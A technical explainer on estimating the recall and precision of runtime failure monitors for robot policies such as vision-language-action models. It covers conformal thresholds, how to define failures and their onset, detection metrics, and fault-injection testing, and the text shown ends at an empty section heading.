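# Estimating the recall and precision of robot runtime monitors without ground-truth labels from deployment

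## What a robot runtime monitor does and why its misses go uncounted

A robot runtime monitor is a program that watches a robot during a task and raises an alarm when the task appears to be failing or likely to fail, so that the robot can stop, back up or call a person before it breaks something. Engineers judge a monitor mainly by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of failed attempts on which the monitor raised an alarm, and precision is the share of its alarms that pointed to a real failure. Both are easy to compute in a laboratory, where someone watches every attempt and records how it ended, but nobody does this for a working fleet. Recall is especially hard to compute there because it depends on the number of failures that raised no alarm, which nobody counts.

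### The policy and what a monitor reads

The monitored robots run a policy, a learned controller that turns observations and an instruction into actions. The general-purpose kind is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting VLA failures, describes how one works. The model takes in camera images, a plain-language instruction and the robot's current state, and outputs a chunk of actions for the next several timesteps. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, then the model takes in new images and plans again. An episode is one attempt at one instructed task, from start to success, failure or timeout.

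*SAFE* cites success rates for these policies of 80 to 90% on tasks in their training data and 30 to 60% on tasks outside it. Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that changes in the shape and position of objects, the lighting, or the phrasing of the instruction can disrupt a VLA. Designers may be unable to foresee the resulting failures, so a monitor that checks only for known faults is not enough.

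Most monitors reduce the episode so far to a single number, a failure score, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They differ in the inputs they use to compute it. The monitor in *SAFE* uses the policy's internal features, which are the values in the network's last layer just before they become actions. A small second network, trained on episodes with known outcomes, turns those values into a score. Other monitors use only the actions and check, for example, whether the planned motion is smooth. Others use camera images. They may measure how far the current view is from the views in past successful runs, or query a vision-language model (a model that takes in pictures and text and outputs text) about whether the job is going well. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine scores computed from observations, actions or both.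 The most consistent performer used observations alone, though no score was best everywhere.

### Sentinel, a monitor with two checks

Sentinel combines an action check with an image check. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, designed it around two different ways that learned policies fail. Sometimes the robot moves erratically, jittering between plans or colliding with things. At other times it moves smoothly towards the wrong result, or stalls.

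The action-consistency check is meant to detect erratic behaviour. In the experiments, the policy planned 16 actions at a time and carried out the first 4 or 8 before planning again, so each new plan overlapped with the unused part of the old one. When the policy is working properly, the two plans should roughly agree where they overlap. The check samples a batch of plans each time (32 in some tasks, 256 in others) and computes a statistical distance between the old and new batches over the timesteps they share. It uses batches because a policy may have two good ways round an obstacle and pick between them by chance, so comparing single plans would be misleading. The check adds up these distances over the episode, so that mild but persistent jitter also counts, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

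The progress check sends a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model is prompted to write questions about the scene, answer them, assess the progress and end with a verdict of "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o, one of the models in the 2024 experiments, took 14 seconds on average to respond, and Agia and colleagues queried the model only twice per episode. They argue that a stalled robot can wait that long. Execution stops if either check raises a warning.

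How much each check contributes depends heavily on the kind of failure. In a simulated task where two robot arms had to lay a blanket over a box, the policy tended to let go too early, but quite smoothly. The action check caught 12% of the failures in this task. A vision-language model, with a vote over three prompts, caught 85%, and the two checks together caught 88%, with false alarms on 11% of the successful runs. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, the two checks together caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. A monitor with a true recall of 80% would still catch all ten failures about one time in nine, so this result isn't decisive.

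Sentinel's tests used policies trained for one task each, and only its vision-language half took a written task description as input. *SAFE* tried the action check on VLAs, with mixed results. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 50% is guessing. On one benchmark, the action check reached 83 to 85% with π0-FAST but only 47 to 48% with the related π0. Those trials sampled 10 plans per step for speed, which may partly explain the weak results. Another VLA, OpenVLA, plans one action at a time, so its successive plans have no overlap to compare.

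### Thresholds set on successful runs

A monitor's score is useful only once someone picks a threshold, and the common way to pick one uses only successful runs. The method is conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a set of past examples to bound how often a new example will fall outside their range. For Sentinel's action check, the final scores of M successful episodes are sorted from low to high. If δ is the tolerable false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score whose rank is (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up. With 50 runs and δ at 5%, that is the 49th lowest score.

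If a new successful episode comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it lands above the threshold with probability at most δ. Because Sentinel's running total can only grow, a bound on the final score also holds at every earlier moment. For a 5% bound, the rule requires at least 19 successful runs, because with fewer the formula gives a rank that does not exist. The chair experiment had ten, which can support a bound no tighter than one in eleven, or about 9%.

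Variants of this recipe are common. Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary over the course of the episode, following the average score of successful runs plus a margin, as do *SAFE*, *SAFECAST* (2026) and *FailureSpot* (2026). *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates two thresholds, one for observations and one for actions, and flags an episode only when the monitor crosses both. *SAFE* learns its score from both failures and successes but sets its threshold using only successes.

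This approach is attractive because nobody has to collect failures, which Xu and colleagues describe as slow, expensive and sometimes infeasible. But the guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs. A monitor that sounds an alarm on a random 5% of episodes, regardless of what the robot does, meets the 5% bound with a recall of only 5%. A monitor that never sounds an alarm also meets the bound. Agia and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that their calibration does not guarantee the detection of failures, and that such a guarantee would require either failure data or assumptions about what the unfamiliar conditions look like.

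Even the false-alarm bound holds only while conditions match those of the ordinary runs used to set the thresholds. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel their robot had to fold, or replaced it with one of a different colour, most methods performed worse with those thresholds, and some flagged nearly every episode, including successful ones.

Conformal prediction can also limit how often a monitor misses unsafe situations. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, tune a warning system to miss no more than a chosen share ε of unsafe situations, using as few as 1/ε data points. But the method needs examples of unsafe situations. According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), N unsafe examples allow a miss rate no lower than 1/(N + 1), so a 5% bound requires 19 of them. Collecting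 19 from a robot that fails once in a hundred episodes means running about 1,900 episodes and knowing how each one ended.

### Four rates and a fleet of 10,000 episodes

Two more rates complete the set. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes on which the monitor raises an alarm. Failure prevalence is the share of all episodes that truly fail. Precision also needs a slightly fuller definition than the one above, because an alarm may interrupt the robot: it is the share of alarmed episodes that truly fail, or would have failed if left alone. Write r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and p for prevalence. Then

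precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The numerator of precision is the share of all episodes that fail and set off an alarm. The denominator is that share plus the share of all episodes that succeed and set off an alarm.

A hypothetical fleet runs 10,000 episodes, of which 1% fail. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These round numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

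| | Task failed | Task succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 80 out of 575, or about 14%. Six alarms in seven are false, although the monitor raises a false alarm on only one successful episode in twenty. This happens because there are 99 times as many successes as failures, so even that small error rate produces 495 false alarms, compared with 80 correct ones.

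This is also why precision does not carry over from a test set to the field. Half of the episodes in the chair experiment were failures, and on a set with that failure rate the fleet's monitor would have a precision of 94% with the same recall and false-alarm rate. Its precision would also be high on a VLA that failed 40% of the time or more on unfamiliar tasks, but few people would leave such a robot to work unattended.

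### What the operator can see

The fleet's log records whether each episode set off an alarm, so the operator knows the two row totals, 575 and 9,425. If alarms do not interrupt episodes and somebody checks how each of the 575 alarmed episodes ended, the operator can split them into 80 failures and 495 successes and calculate precision. The operator can also closely estimate the false-alarm rate, because almost all of the silent episodes (those without an alarm) are successes, whatever the exact number of misses.

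Recall is still unknown. A second fleet could have the same 575 alarms, the same 80 real failures among them and the same 9,425 silent episodes, but 80 failures among the silent episodes where the first fleet has 20. Its recall would be 50%. Its false-alarm rate would be 5.03%, compared with 5.00% for the first fleet, and the operator couldn't tell the two fleets apart from what is on the screen. Someone would have to notice that 0.8% of the silent episodes failed rather than 0.2%.

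Misses go uncounted partly because they are rare. In the first fleet, one silent episode in 471 is a miss. A reviewer who watches 100 randomly chosen silent recordings will find no miss about four times out of five, and might well conclude that the monitor catches everything. A useful audit needs far more than 100 recordings.

Some failures are false successes, in which the robot's own check records a success although the task was not done. This check is usually a simple test of the final scene. If the instruction was to shelve the blue mug and the test only checks whether a mug is on the shelf, the red mug passes. Agia and colleagues found a related case in simulation, where a policy could pass the test by closing all three lids of a box but damage the lids on the way. They removed runs with unacceptable behaviour from the calibration data by hand, reasoning that a monitor calibrated on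 them might treat the damage as normal. If the monitor and the success check rely on the same camera view, they may well go wrong on the same episodes, and the monitor's misses would then be concentrated among episodes logged as successes.

Labelling episodes takes time. Xu and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,000 runs in the simulated tasks but only 50 in the robot hardware tasks, because real runs take more human time. For *SAFE*'s real-robot tests, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, or 780 labelled episodes in all. That is a lot of work for a laboratory, but it is less than a tenth of the example fleet's log of 10,000 episodes. Watching the whole log at three minutes per episode would take 500 hours. Some outcomes also don't appear in the recording. A customer may complain about a badly packed parcel two weeks later without anyone tracing the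 complaint back to the episode, or the problem may never be discovered.

Alarms also prevent the operator from seeing outcomes. Sentinel halts the robot on a warning, and *SAFE* describes an alarm as either aborting the task or bringing in a person to take over. In both cases the policy doesn't finish the episode on its own, so the operator can't tell which of the 575 alarmed episodes would have failed. The split into 80 true alarms and 495 false ones therefore goes uncounted, like the misses. Agia and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by letting the policy run to the end and applying the monitor to the recordings afterwards. A fleet operator can do the same only by letting robots continue after an alarm, and in the example about 80 of those episodes would then end in failure despite the warning.

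## Deciding what counts as a failure and as a detection

The 80 caught failures and 20 misses in the example fleet's table depend on the evaluator's rules for which episodes count as failures and which alarms count as detections. The same recordings and alarms can give very different recalls under different rules. It is best to write the rules down before collecting data, because anyone who has already seen the results will be tempted to choose the rule that makes the monitor look good.

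### Which episodes failed

Robots sometimes drop an object and pick it up again. If the evaluator looks only at the outcome, an episode with such a slip is a success, and an alarm during the slip is a false alarm. Suppose that 200 of the fleet's 9,900 successful episodes contain a slip, and that the monitor raised an alarm on 100 of them. If the evaluator counts slips as failures instead, the fleet has 300 failures, of which the monitor caught 180. Its recall drops from 80% to 60% and its precision rises from 14% to 31%, even though the alarms are the same. The right choice depends on what the alarm is for. A person who has to walk over to the robot doesn't want to be called about a slip the robot can fix, but if the robot is carrying glass, the monitor should catch the slip.

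A clock detects every timeout, so a timeout should count as detected only if the monitor flags the stall well before the time limit. If 40 of the fleet's 100 failures are timeouts and the monitor catches 80 failures, including all the timeouts, its overall recall is 80% but its recall on the other 60 failures is only 67%. Reporting timeouts separately shows this difference. A tight time limit also turns slow successes into failures.

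A robot that does the wrong task well is harder to handle, because its movements look normal. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a toy mixer and two cups of different colours, and told it which cup to put in the mixer. Loading the other cup is a failure, even if the robot does it neatly. Their monitor checks for unfamiliar internal features and inconsistent plans, and they acknowledge that it can miss a robot that ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans may look normal. If the success check also ignores the cup's colour, the episode becomes a false success.

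People and models can disagree about whether two instructions ask for the same task. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a language model reworded robot instructions and a second model checked that the meaning was the same. One of the researchers later judged that 78 of the 240 rewordings used in the tests changed the task. An evaluator should therefore write down each task's required end state rather than rely on the instruction alone.

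### When the failure began

Labeling a whole episode takes little work, but the label doesn't show whether an alarm came in time. To judge that, the evaluator needs a label for each moment, or at least a failure onset, the moment from which the episode counts as failing. In the failed runs studied in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), the onset came on average 40% of the way through the episode with the policy OpenVLA and 48% with π0, so the robot was doing nothing wrong for nearly half of a typical failed recording.

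Which moments are labelled as failure affects training as well as scoring. *SAFE* applies the failure label to every moment of a failed run. Park and colleagues instead trained a monitor to identify which moments indicate failure, using only episode labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, was about 19 points higher than with uniform labels. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, suspected that moments after the onset of failure teach a monitor to recognise runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail. Training only on moments before the onset improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest competing learned monitor.

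Researchers place the onset of a failure differently. Podolinsky and colleagues place it where the policy makes an obvious mistake, or stalls so badly that somebody needs to step in. Park and colleagues place it at the first irreversible mistake, or where the robot's behaviour is clearly beyond recovery and the robot is not correcting it. Seligmann and colleagues don't mark an onset. They argue that because their robots may retry a failed step, any single point of failure is arbitrary, and that annotating one takes a lot of work.

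Park and colleagues provide some evidence on how far people agree about onset. They had GPT-5.2, which can interpret video frames, mark the onset in 76 failed runs, then asked four machine-learning researchers whether they agreed with each mark, allowing for small shifts in time. The researchers agreed in 90.7% of the 304 ratings, but at least one of them disagreed on a quarter of the runs. Independent annotators would probably disagree more often, because these raters saw the model's mark before judging, which tends to pull people towards it. None of the raters placed their own mark, so the study doesn't measure how many seconds apart two people's marks would be.

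### One dropped cup under three rules

In a hypothetical trial, a robot has 60 seconds to put a cup in a bin. At 20 seconds it drops the cup on the table. It tries to pick the cup up, and at 30 seconds knocks it out of reach. It then keeps grasping at the empty table until time runs out. The monitor raises its only alarm at 26 seconds.

| Detection rule | Verdict on the alarm at 26 seconds |
|---|---|
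| Any alarm during a failed episode counts | Detection |
| The alarm must come by the first obvious mistake, at 20 seconds | Missed failure, 6 seconds late |
| The alarm must come after the failure is irreversible, at 30 seconds | False alarm, 4 seconds early |

*SAFE* and Park and colleagues accept any alarm in their main scores, while Podolinsky and colleagues also report how many alarms come at or before the onset. An evaluator who labels each moment and checks every alarm against the label at that moment rejects alarms raised while the robot could still recover, perhaps without meaning to. This may seem perverse, since that is when a person could have saved the task. If the evaluator allowed alarms up to five seconds before the onset, an alarm in that window would count as a detection instead of a false alarm.

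An alarm must come early enough for somebody to act on it. If the operator needs ten seconds to reach the robot, an alarm at 26 seconds cannot prevent anything that happens at 30. Computing time adds to the delay. Sentinel's progress check has a 14-second delay, so the operator would learn of a problem visible at 26 seconds at about 40. Tests on recordings can hide this delay if they give an alarm the timestamp of the video frame that caused it. Seligmann and colleagues had to test the slower rival monitors on recordings because those monitors could not keep up with a live robot.

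### Scores that need no threshold

Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure used above for Sentinel's action check on VLAs. It is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, and 1.0 means perfect separation. *SAFE* and *Foresight* (2026) score each run by its highest value at any moment, because crossing the alarm threshold once is enough to set off an alarm. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so it is easier to compare across test sets than precision.

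Seligmann and colleagues prefer AUCPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common failures are, and a monitor that guesses at random gets an AUCPR roughly equal to the failure rate of the test set.

A good value on either measure doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, because an operator has to run the monitor at one threshold. On a block-stacking task with a VLA called X-VLA, one of the two checks in VLA-FAIL had an AUCPR of 0.83. When Seligmann and colleagues set that check's threshold by conformal prediction at the 5% level, it caught only 7% of the failures. They had 20 successful runs for calibration, and they point out that a single outlier among so few can raise the threshold a lot. Under the ranking rule described earlier for Sentinel, the threshold for 20 runs at the 5% level is the highest calibration score.

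### Scores that reward early alarms

AUROC and AUCPR give full credit for an alarm in the last second of a run. *SAFE* therefore also reports the average time of the first alarm on failed runs, as a fraction of the run, with a miss counted as 1. Park and colleagues use time-weighted accuracy, which gives a detected failure less credit the later the alarm comes. If a cup falls at 20 seconds, an alarm at 2 seconds scores better on both measures than one at 19, even if no sign of the fall was visible at 2 seconds.

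Measuring from the onset avoids that. Park and colleagues found that their monitor's alarms came before the onset by 2 to 8% of the run on average, while alarms from one version of SAFE came after it by 27% of the run with OpenVLA on unfamiliar tasks. These averages cover only the failures that a monitor caught, and early and late alarms can cancel out. Podolinsky and colleagues use early recall, the share of all failed runs with an alarm at or before the onset. They choose the threshold to keep early recall above one bound and the false-alarm rate below another. Without a shift to new tasks, both bounds held in every case where the method could certify a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm bound held in only 40 to 86% of such cases. The method also needs a calibration set of failed runs with marked onsets.

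AUCPDT, the area under the penalized detection time curve, needs neither a threshold nor an onset. Seligmann and colleagues rescale each episode to run from 0 to 1. For a failed episode e and a threshold τ, they define

PDTₑ(τ) = the first time t at which the score reaches τ, or 1 if it never does.

The alarm for the dropped cup gets 26/60, or 0.43, wherever the onset lies. A miss gets 1 because the time limit will reveal the failure anyway. Averaging over the failed episodes gives one detection time for each threshold, and each threshold also has a precision. The calculation discards any threshold that another one matches or beats on both precision and detection time, with a strict gain on at least one. It then sorts the remaining K thresholds by precision, from P₁ to P_K = 1, and adds up

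AUCPDT = Σ (Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁) × PDTₖ, for k = 2 to K.

A lower value is better. The sum starts from the failure rate of the test set, because a monitor that raises an alarm at time 0 in every episode already has that precision.

A monitor with no useful signal, whose detection time stays at 1, therefore scores one minus the failure rate, which is the policy's success rate. This matches the published figures, in which X-VLA succeeded in 46% of the block-stacking runs and Sentinel's action check, which had no useful signal there, scored 0.46. Because this baseline depends on the success rate, AUCPDT values from different tasks are not directly comparable. With X-VLA, VLA-FAIL scored 0.08 on stacking T-shaped objects and 0.22 on filling a drawer. The baselines for those tasks were 0.21 and 0.71, so the drawer result is better relative to its baseline. On the example fleet, where 1% of episodes fail,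 a monitor with no useful signal would score 0.99.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of its two checks crosses a threshold. The feature check measures how far the values in the policy's last layer are from those in the training data. The plan check works like Sentinel's action check, but it uses one plan at a time and scales the disagreement by the robot's speed. Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real-robot tasks, mostly with about 80 runs each. With X-VLA, AUCPR ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 and AUCPDT from 0.08 to 0.28. With another VLA, π0.5, AUCPR ranged from 0.63 to 0.96 and AUCPDT from 0.10 to 0.49. On some tasks, one check alone did better than the two combined. In block stacking with π0.5, for instance, the plan check alone had an AUCPR of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the combination.

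They also used LIBERO-Plus, a simulation benchmark that adds perturbations to standard manipulation tasks, with about 2,400 runs in each of four task suites. The averages were as follows.

| Monitor | X-VLA: AUCPR | X-VLA: AUCPDT | π0.5: AUCPR | π0.5: AUCPDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's action check | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Plan check alone | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Feature check alone | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
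| VLA-FAIL | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

With X-VLA, Sentinel's action check separates failures from successes almost perfectly but detects failures late, so it ranks first by AUCPR and last by AUCPDT. VLA-FAIL has the best AUCPDT with X-VLA. With π0.5, a check based on the spread of sampled actions did better than VLA-FAIL, at 0.43. Scores differ between the two policies partly because X-VLA failed in about 36% of runs and π0.5 in about 17%.

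### When the length of a run gives the answer away

In many tests, a successful run stops when the task is done and a failed one continues to the time limit, so a step counter can separate the two perfectly. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) measured this effect on recorded demonstrations, including defective ones in which the arm dropped a bowl. Successful demonstrations averaged 325 steps, and defective ones ran to the limit of 500. Length alone had an AUROC of 1.000, as did two more elaborate measures. With every recording cut to 324 steps, the AUROC of length fell to 0.500 and those of the other two fell to 0.761 and 0.638. The bowl was already falling by then in 91% of the defective recordings, so the cut left most of the evidence of the defect in place.

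A monitor can pick up run length as a cue even if length isn't one of its inputs. A running total grows as the run continues, and the highest score also tends to be higher in longer runs. If the scores were just noise, independent at every step, the highest score in a 500-step run would exceed the highest in a 325-step run with probability 500/825, for an AUROC of 0.61.

Seligmann and colleagues let every real-robot episode run to the time limit. After a success, the robot returned to its home position and stood still. This makes successful and failed episodes equally long, but a monitor may still be able to tell them apart, because a robot at rest late in the run has probably succeeded. An early-window score avoids both problems by using only the opening steps of every episode, stopping before the quickest success ends, but it doesn't measure how well the monitor detects failures that begin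 later.

The window has to be a fixed number of steps. Cutting each run at half its final length, for example, reveals that length, which isn't known until the run ends. In tests on software agents, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found that much of the apparent gain from such cuts came from leaked length. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with about 0.57 for predictions at fixed points.

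A matched random alarm is a useful baseline when runs differ in length. It sounds at random moments, just often enough to match the monitor's false-alarm rate. If successes last 325 steps and failures 500, a random alarm that sounds in 30% of successes will sound in 42% of failures, because failures last longer. The baseline also shows how many early alarms to expect by chance. If an alarm falls at a random moment in every failed run, and the onset comes on average 40% of the way through, 40% of the failures will have an alarm before the onset. If a monitor raises an alarm on every failed run, its early recall must therefore be well above 40% to show that it can predict failures.

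### A definition to write before collecting data

For the example fleet, the written definition might read:

1. An episode fails if the end state written down for its task is absent at the time limit, or if the robot damages anything on the way. Handling the wrong object is a failure. A slip that the robot corrects in time is not, but the log records it.
2. Timeouts count as failures, and the results also show them separately. If a person interrupts an episode, its outcome is unknown until an auditor assigns one.
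3. The onset is the first visible mistake from which the robot never recovers. Two people mark it independently, without seeing the alarms. If their marks differ by more than two seconds, the evaluator reports the timing results under both.
4. Recall and precision count any alarm that reaches the operator before the time limit. Timely recall counts only alarms that reach the operator no later than five seconds after the onset.
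5. Every result appears beside that of a matched random alarm, and any AUROC uses the same fixed number of opening steps from every episode.

Under this definition, the dropped cup is a failure with its onset at 20 seconds. If the alarm reaches the operator at 26 seconds, it counts towards recall but is one second too late to count towards timely recall.

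## Measuring detection with injected faults and perturbations

Even with a definition of failure, evaluators need failures to test the monitor on, and the example fleet produces only one per hundred episodes. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) points out that waiting for a trained policy to fail by itself is slow and unsafe. Evaluators therefore often cause failures on purpose by introducing a fault, such as a slippery gripper or a delayed camera image, at a moment they choose. They then check whether the monitor raises an alarm.

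The resulting recall applies only to the injected failures. To estimate recall in deployment, the evaluator must also know how common each kind of failure is there and whether the monitor responds to natural failures as it does to injected ones.

### Choosing what to break

The evaluator first lists failure classes, defined by what goes wrong with the task: the robot drops the object, puts it in the wrong place, picks up the wrong one, or stalls. A weak grip, a wet cup or a bad position estimate can each cause the robot to drop a cup. Field records are more likely to show that the cup fell than why it fell, so classes defined by result are easier to match with field records later. Each class should still include several causes, because a monitor may catch a drop caused by a weak grip but miss one caused by a bad position estimate.

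An evaluator can inject faults into the sensors, the motors, the gripper, the scene, the instruction, or the reports that the robot's own skills send back. For hardware faults, *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful checklist of 19 types: seven in the motors and joints, six in the sensors, three in the gripper and three in the power supply. Its fault injector for the physics simulator MuJoCo changes motor strength, joint limits or sensor readings while the robot moves, so a joint can lock suddenly or a grip can weaken gradually. Each fault has four severities, from minor to critical, and can be temporary or permanent. Only some of the 19 seem to be available so far, as the paper names five examples of supported faults and leaves others for later. Nguyen and colleagues built the injector to study what a failing robot collides with, but a monitor test needs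 the same controls.

Testers can introduce faults into the scene without breaking any hardware. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), Shin, Kim and colleagues disturbed runs of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, by shifting the gripper or the object, or by laying the object on its side. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the benchmark on which Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL, changes the conditions from the start of the run. Its 10,030 tasks vary seven factors: camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and the layout of objects. According to *See What Matters* (2026), the benchmark varies the starting pose by adding random offsets to the joint angles and uses a language model to rewrite the instructions.

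Faults in skill reports are easy to leave out of fault-injection tests. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) tests robot agents that choose among ready-made skills such as "navigate" and "press". It injects scheduled faults in a text simulation, which tracks the robot's position and what it can see but doesn't simulate motion or images. In some of its faults, the robot reports that it has arrived but is at the wrong viewpoint, or a button press stops short of the button. A monitor that relies on the skill's report will miss such a fault, and in deployment the failed episode could be counted as a success.

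### Severity, timing and what the robot actually received

The severities should range from faults the robot can tolerate to faults that make the task fail. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) shows how hard this is to arrange. In a simulated task where an arm moves a block to a target zone, Joy injected four kinds of fault at three severities, with five runs at each. A language model planned the motion in 75 runs, and a fixed script planned it in another 75 with the same random seeds. The results with the language model were as follows.

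| Fault | Failed runs at low, medium and high severity |
|---|---|
| Delayed sensor data | 0, 0 and 0 of 5 |
| Slipping grip | 2, 3 and 4 of 5 |
| Target moved out of reach | 5, 5 and 5 of 5 |
| Corrupted plan text | 5, 5 and 5 of 5 |

Only the slipping grip produced both outcomes. The delayed data had no effect, partly because the simulator never applied the longer delays. Joy requested delays of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history when the robot made its plan, so every run had a delay of 0.5 seconds. This put the block's recorded position off by 2.5 cm, which was within the tolerance of the gripper's 8 cm opening. An evaluator who looked only at the settings would conclude that the robot can cope with a delay of 1.5 seconds.

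Random faults need the same care. If the simulator applies a 1% chance of slipping at each of its 240 steps per second, the chance of a slip within one second is 91%. Joy therefore drew once per lift to decide whether a slip would occur. The log should record both the fault that the evaluator requested and the fault that the robot received, with the latter's time and size.

The timing of disturbances affects which failures the test covers. Shin and colleagues concentrated theirs around the grasp, on average 3.3 timesteps before it. This suited their study of recovery, but a monitor test with the same timing would reveal little about failures while the robot carries or places the object. They also excluded irreversible cases such as physical damage, which an operator may care about most.

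A failure can begin later than the fault injection that causes it. For example, a sensor that starts drifting slowly at 10 seconds may not spoil the task until 40 seconds. The log should therefore record the injection and the failure onset separately, with the onset marked by the rule the evaluator wrote down beforehand.

### Checking that the fault caused a failure

Many injected faults do not make the task fail. Shin and colleagues' baseline policy, UD-VLA, succeeded in 91.3% of ordinary LIBERO runs and 56.3% of runs with a disturbance. An evaluator who labelled every disturbed run a failure would get more than half of the labels wrong, and a monitor that raised an alarm on exactly the runs that failed would appear to have a recall of 44%. Four other policies succeeded in 27 to 51% of the disturbed runs, so labels for one policy cannot be reused for another.

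*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared two versions of a policy on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. Among the tasks with a changed camera position, one version succeeded on 71 that the other failed, and the reverse happened on 9. Because two versions can have different outcomes on the same task, the evaluator has to run the policy and label each run by its own outcome.

Failures are also scarce under some perturbations. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 98.3% of the LIBERO-Plus runs with changed lighting but only 66.0% of those with a changed starting pose. At these rates, collecting 100 failures takes about 5,900 runs with changed lighting and about 300 with a changed starting pose. If all seven factors had the same number of runs, about half of this policy's failures would come from changes to the camera position and the starting pose.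 A single recall over all the failures would mostly measure how well the monitor detects failures caused by this policy's weaknesses.

For each run with a fault, the evaluator should run a clean control with the same task, starting scene and random seed. If the clean run succeeds and the faulty one fails, the fault probably caused the failure. If both fail, the failure is real but may be unrelated to the fault, so it should not count towards recall for that fault class. If the policy samples its actions, both runs must use the same random draws. A real robot cannot repeat a run exactly, so the evaluator can only compare failure rates with and without the fault over many runs.

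Injected faults can account for only a small share of the failures in the runs that contain them. Hübel and colleagues tested their agent on 161 tasks with and without faults, keeping the other settings unchanged. With a language model of 27 billion parameters, the agent failed in 43.3% of runs with faults and 37.1% of runs without them. If no fault turned a failure into a success, the faults caused only about one in seven of the failures in the runs with faults.

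Clean controls also show how many detections are accidental. A monitor that raises an alarm on a share f of clean runs will raise some alarms on faulty runs for reasons unrelated to the fault. If these happen independently, a measured recall r corresponds to a true response to the fault of

d = (r − f) / (1 − f).

With a recall of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, d is 26%. Alarms before the injection are an obvious sign of this, and the evaluator should report them separately.

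### When the edit supplies the label

In all of these tests except the text simulation, the outcome depends on simulated physics. For some other test sets, researchers fix the label when they make each example. Pacaud and colleagues did this by altering successful runs. In simulation, they changed the robot's actions in one step, for example by leaving the gripper open or aiming it slightly to one side. They couldn't change the actions in recordings of real robots, so they changed the instruction. A recording of a robot putting a spoon in a bowl becomes a failure if the new instruction asks for the spoon beside the bowl. They also replaced the final image with the first one, so that the robot appeared to have done nothing.

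This method produces thousands of labelled examples with little effort, including 1,000 execution tests from simulation and another 1,000 from real recordings. But the examples don't show robots recovering from failures, and an edited recording doesn't show how a robot behaves as it fails. The robot in the spoon example did its original task correctly, so a monitor that looks for hesitation or jitter has nothing to detect.

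*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two approaches. Its benchmark, LIBERO-Anomaly-10, injects three anomalies into ten simulated tasks. The gripper stays open when it should close, the gripper's friction drops to zero while it holds an object, or the arm heads for the wrong compartment of a desk organiser. Physics determines how the object moves, but the benchmark labels every moment before the injection as normal and every moment after it as abnormal, regardless of what happens to the task.

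Generated video should be labelled according to what it shows. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) used a world model, a network that generates video from a starting image and a sequence of robot motions. They took the motion from a recorded failure and applied it to the opening scene of a successful run. They made 108 such attempts for an industrial task in which two arms handle reels, and selected 75 clips that showed a failure. Of these, 69 showed the intended failure. If they had labelled all 108 clips with the intended failure, at least a third of the labels would have been unreliable. They trained a detector on the clips and tested it on real recordings.

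| Source | What changes | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Plus* | Seven kinds of condition, from the start | Outcome of the run |
| Shin and colleagues | Position of gripper or object, near the grasp | Outcome of the run |
| Joy | Sensor delay, grip, target or plan text | Outcome of the run |
| Hübel and colleagues | Robot state and skill reports, in text | Outcome of the run |
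| Zhou and colleagues | Gripper, friction or destination | Time of the injection |
| Pacaud and colleagues | Actions, instruction or final image | The edit |
| Santhosh and colleagues | Motion in a generated video | Review of the video |

A test that runs the policy can still be unrealistic if the simulation omits conditions that affect the result. Hübel and colleagues repeated 39 of their tasks in Habitat, a simulator with rendered images and physical motion. Of the 293 runs that succeeded in the text simulation, 168 (57.3%) also succeeded in Habitat. A text simulation can test a monitor that reads skill reports, but not one that depends on camera images.

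### Recall for each class

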